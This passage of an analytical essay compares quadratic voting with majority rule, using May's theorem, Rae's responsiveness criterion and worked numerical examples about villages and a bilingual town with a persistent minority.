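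Boston's school assignment system shows how this can happen. The city reserved half the seats at each school for children who lived nearby. Suppose 100 nearby children and 100 others apply for 100 seats, and the school ranks them by lottery number. If it fills the 50 reserved seats first, the nearby children with the best numbers take them. The remaining nearby children have poor numbers, so nearly all the open seats go to children from elsewhere. Each group gets about 50 seats, as it would with no reserve. If the school fills the open seats first, nearby children get about 25 of them and then the 50 reserved seats, for a total of about 75. Boston's order of filling seats unintentionally undermined the reserve, and the city dropped the reserve after economists pointed this out.

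Quadratic voting has details of the same kind, including the cost exponent, the refund and the expiry of credits. But the list of how many credits each number of votes requires is short, so a resident can dispute it far more easily than the order in which a computer fills seats. The reason for using the square is harder to see, and few residents could check it.

Weyl (2020), in *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, accepted much of this criticism. He found "an authoritarian technocratic perspective on social change" in *Radical Markets*, the 2018 book in which he and Posner proposed quadratic voting among other reforms. He thought the book's economics treated people as isolated individuals facing a single central designer. For quadratic voting, he asked whether a couple should be inside or outside the square root, meaning whether they should count as one voter or two. Two partners with 100 credits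 each can cast 20 votes on an issue if they count separately, but only about 14 if they count as one. Weyl thought the right answer was almost always somewhere in between, and a theorem about isolated voters cannot determine where.

Weyl still supported experiments with the rule and knew of no large-scale harm from its use, but he feared that enthusiasts in the technology world would impose it from above. Hitzig and Weyl (2020), in *A Crossroads, Not an Island*, had defended the book on grounds other than welfare. They were answering the legal scholar Hanoch Dagan, who thought it paid too little attention to autonomy. They argued that people become individuals through their particular mix of communities, and that a fundamental value of the book's proposals is to strengthen people's agency through those communities.

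Charging voters the square of the number of votes they cast suits the aim of adding up willingness to pay. If the aim is instead cooperation between communities, the choice of price ought to be reconsidered, and keeping the square needs a separate argument.

### The assumptions behind majority rule

Defenders of quadratic voting can reply that a town without it still has a voting rule, and that majority rule has an aim built into it too. The best-known argument for majority rule comes from the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions:

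- It always gives exactly one result, which may be a tie.
- It depends on how many people vote each way and not on who they are (anonymity).
- It treats the two options alike, so that if everyone switched sides the result would switch too (neutrality).
- If the group is tied or favours A, and one voter moves towards A, the group then favours A (positive responsiveness).

The proof starts from anonymity, which makes the result depend only on the number of votes for each option. Suppose the numbers are equal and A wins. If everyone switches sides, neutrality requires B to win, but the numbers are the same as before, so anonymity requires A to win. Equal numbers must therefore give a tie. If one person then moves to A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner, and A still wins if others follow.

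May's theorem assumes that a voter contributes nothing except a direction. In the notation of Hansen's lecture slides (2009), each person's input is 1, 0 or −1. Ann, Bob and Carol therefore always count as two votes against one, whatever Carol would pay. People sometimes take the theorem to prove more than it does. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), which models voting in alliances, cites it to describe majority rule as the only fair voting scheme.

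Quadratic voting meets May's four conditions in spirit. The result doesn't depend on voters' names, votes for either option have the same prices, and an extra vote for A can only help A. Quadratic voting differs from majority rule in what voters can put on the ballot. WordDisk's *May's Theorem* notes that a wide variety of rules satisfy the conditions once voters can rate the options. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* connects anonymity with voting equality, one of Dahl's criteria for democracy, but both rules are anonymous in this sense. An argument from equality for majority rule therefore needs a stronger idea of equality, such as Laurence and Sher's equal opportunity for influence.

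One traditional reason for leaving the intensity of preferences out of voting rules was that nobody could observe it. Pricing votes weakens that argument, but it does not address the argument that intensity should not count even when everyone can see it.

### Getting one's way, and getting what matters

A second defence of majority rule starts with people who must choose a voting rule before they know what they will vote on. The political scientist Douglas Rae proposed in 1969 that such people would want the rule that gives them the best chance of being on the winning side. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) calls this chance a voter's responsiveness.

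Suppose five people are each equally likely to favour or oppose any future proposal, independently. Under majority rule, each person gets their way if at least two of the other four agree with them, which happens 69 percent of the time. If one person decides everything, that person always gets their way and the others do half the time, for an average of 60 percent. If a proposal needs all five votes to pass, each person gets their way only 53 percent of the time.

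Rae and Michael Taylor, and later others, showed that a rule maximises a weighted sum of everyone's responsiveness if and only if it is a weighted majority rule, in which each person has a fixed number of votes. With equal weights, this is simple majority rule. Nakada and colleagues extend the approach to people who don't know how likely different patterns of opinion are. Their minimum requirement is that at least one person gets their way more than half the time, because otherwise a rule that always made the opposite decision would serve everyone at least as well.

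In the following example, majority rule meets Rae's standard and quadratic voting fails even the minimum. Three villages, each with 30 people, vote on three proposals. Each proposal would bring every resident of one village $300 and cost everybody else $100.

| | Majority rule | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that pass | None | All three |
| Share of votes in which each person gets their way | Two-thirds | One-third |
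| Net gain to each person, before paying for votes | $0 | $100 |

Each proposal passes in the money version because its supporters' $9,000 outweighs its opponents' $6,000. It also passes when each voter has 100 credits, by about 271 votes to 181. Everybody is on the losing side in two of the three decisions but is better off overall. Rae's measure, responsiveness, counts a victory worth $300 the same as one worth $100, so it ignores the difference in strength of preference that quadratic voting was designed to register.

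The reply about majority rule is right that neither May nor Rae shows that majority rule is neutral about aims, but this doesn't mean that majority rule serves an aim utilitarians reject. Nakada and colleagues cite a 2012 result by the economists Patrick Schmitz and Thomas Tröger for a single decision between two options, where nothing distinguishes one voter from another beforehand. Of the rules that give people no reason to exaggerate how much they care, a utilitarian should then choose majority rule. Quadratic voting can do better only because it uses money or influence over other issues to discourage exaggeration. So the two sides may share an aim and disagree about whether to bring money or a longer ballot into the decision.

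### Choosing a rule without knowing one's own side

The three villages would adopt quadratic voting unanimously, which seems to meet the objection fully, since the citizens would have chosen the rule. Casella and Sanchez summarise a more general theory for storable votes, in which a person who doesn't yet know which proposals will matter most can expect to do better with a bonus vote than under majority rule. The theory covers several patterns of opinion but assumes that people's preferences are independent. A persistent minority breaks that assumption, because its members vote together and already know they belong to it.

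Consider a town in which 60 of 100 voters speak one language and 40 another. The town votes on ten issues a year, and the 60 win them all under majority rule. Each of the 60 would pay $100 to win any one of the issues. Each of the 40 would pay $300 to win on school lessons and $300 to win on street signs, and doesn't care about the rest. Under quadratic voting, the minority would win both of its issues. In the money version, winning each issue is worth $12,000 in total to the minority and $6,000 to the majority. In the credit version, with 100 credits per voter for the year, the minority would cast about 283 votes on each issue and the majority about 190.

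If nobody knew which group they would belong to, everyone would have a 60 percent chance of losing $200 and a 40 percent chance of gaining $600 from the change. That is an average gain of $120, so people who care about the average would adopt quadratic voting. Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning to defend utilitarianism, while Rawls thought that people behind a veil of ignorance would protect themselves against the worst position. Both approaches favour quadratic voting in this town, but they can disagree in others. If the 40 would pay only $140 for each of their issues, they lose both in the money version, by $6,000 to $5,600. People who care about the average would accept that, but more cautious people might insist that a group that never wins should win sometimes.

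The voting rule people would choose without knowing their own circumstances depends on what a theorist assumes about their attitude to risk. This ignorance makes people impartial, which is valuable, but it doesn't determine how they should weigh a large loss for a few against small gains for many. Also, no citizens have actually chosen a voting rule without knowing, for example, what language they speak.

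Real unanimity can mislead as well. Nakada and colleagues describe a group considering a two-thirds rule for an amendment. The amendment's supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of the group agree with them, so both sides vote for the rule, and at least one side is wrong. Economists call this spurious unanimity. A group could make the same mistake with quadratic voting. The 60 might adopt it because they believe the 40 hardly care about school lessons, while the 40 adopt it because they know they care strongly.

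### Voting on the voting rule

Suppose someone proposes that the town adopt quadratic voting for next year's ten issues, and everyone already knows which language they speak. Each of the 60 stands to lose $200, and each of the 40 stands to gain $600.

| Rule for deciding on adoption | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 40 | 60 | Rejected |
| Two-thirds majority needed | 40 | 60 | Rejected |
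| Quadratic voting with money | $24,000 | $12,000 | Adopted |
| Quadratic voting with credits, no other issue on the ballot | 400 votes | 600 votes | Rejected |

If the choice between the rules is itself put to a vote, majority rule wins under majority rule and the money version wins under the money version. The second result is partly a matter of logic. If the money version always picks the side with the larger total willingness to pay, the total gain from using it can never be negative, so in theory people who already voted this way would always vote to keep it. This argument will not persuade the 60. Voting with credits gives the same result as majority rule, as it does in any vote on a single question.

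To avoid the problem in the table, the town would need a rule for choosing between voting rules, then a rule for choosing that rule, and so on without end. The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied a way to end this regress. They called a voting rule self-stable if no other rule could win enough support to replace it in a vote held under the original rule. Nakada and colleagues report that Barberà and Jackson found that a self-stable rule may not exist among rules that treat all voters alike, and also found conditions under which one does. Stability is also a weak reason to adopt a rule. In the town with two languages, majority rule is stable against quadratic voting, and the minority objects precisely to the majority's power to keep it in place.

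In practice, existing institutions end the regress. A committee chairman arranged the vote in Colorado, a council member helped run the one in Harlem, and the Optimism Collective changed its own rule after every round. The regress affects every voting rule, so it is no special reason to reject quadratic voting. But it does mean that a persistent minority has to persuade the majority to give something up. The three villages, where every group loses on the issue it cares about most, would adopt quadratic voting at once, while the town with one permanent loser would not.

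The minority could try to pay the majority to give way. If each of the 40 paid $450, each of the 60 would receive $300, and after the payment each minority member would gain $150 and each majority member $100. But a group that had to pay to avoid permanent defeat could fairly call the price unjust, and a poor group could not afford it.

The objection asks that citizens settle the aim, but this is not neutral either, because they have to use some procedure, and in most places a majority has the final say. A member of the 40 can answer that leaving the prior question to politics leaves it to the 60. Anyone who presses the objection therefore needs a reason to think majority rule is a better starting point than the alternatives. The reason most often available is that people already accept it. Acceptance matters because citizens who lose under a familiar rule are more likely to comply, but it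 is a much weaker reason among people who have lost under that rule for fifty years.

### Trials and advisory votes

Supporters often propose trying the rule on a small scale first. RadicalxChange's *Radical Markets And The Question Of Rational Design* (2018), by an enthusiast who looked for criticisms of the book *Radical Markets*, concedes that some proposals may demand too much attention but holds that such concerns "do not suffice to recommend against serious experimentation". This seems right for a hackathon prize, because the organisers can choose whatever aim they like.

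A trial on public questions still needs a standard of success, and choosing a standard means choosing an aim. A utilitarian would look at whether total welfare had risen. Laurence and Sher would want to know whether citizens had an equal opportunity to influence the result, and Cowen would ask what sort of groups had grown. The 60 might just notice that they had lost two votes. Residents can argue about the standard if the town announces it before the trial, but letting the organisers pick one afterwards repeats the problem on a smaller scale.

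Officials have more discretion after an advisory vote because they can depart from the result, as Colorado's House Democrats could. Hitzig's worry applies when officials cite the ranking as though it had made the decision for them. A simple precaution is to publish the number of people on each side next to the number of votes. If the clinic wins one count and loses the other, the council has to say which it is following and why, and residents can dispute its aims in public.

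### How much of the objection remains

A useful test of any version of quadratic voting is whether a citizen who rejects its aim would still have reason to adopt it. The money version does badly on this test. Its main attraction is the proof that it finds the efficient option, which matters little to a citizen who doesn't want decisions to follow total willingness to pay. Posner and Weyl's argument that people should be free to express themselves more strongly doesn't depend on the proof, but it has to outweigh the advantage the money version gives the rich. For binding laws, the objection that the money version answers a political question in advance keeps nearly all its force unless the citizens have themselves chosen efficiency as their aim.

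A citizen who rejects utilitarianism might still accept equal credits as a fair division of influence. This defence does not require the credit version to be optimal, and the objection to expert rule largely lapses if voters adopt the system after an open argument. The objection still applies to whoever controls the supporting decisions. The town would need some other rule to decide who receives credits, when they expire and who may add a question, because a credit ballot on those matters would depend on the answers. It would also need to let people reconsider the system. If the 60 could repeal it whenever they lost on street signs, the minority would be protected only while the majority tolerated losing. If they could never repeal it, one generation would have settled the aim for the next.
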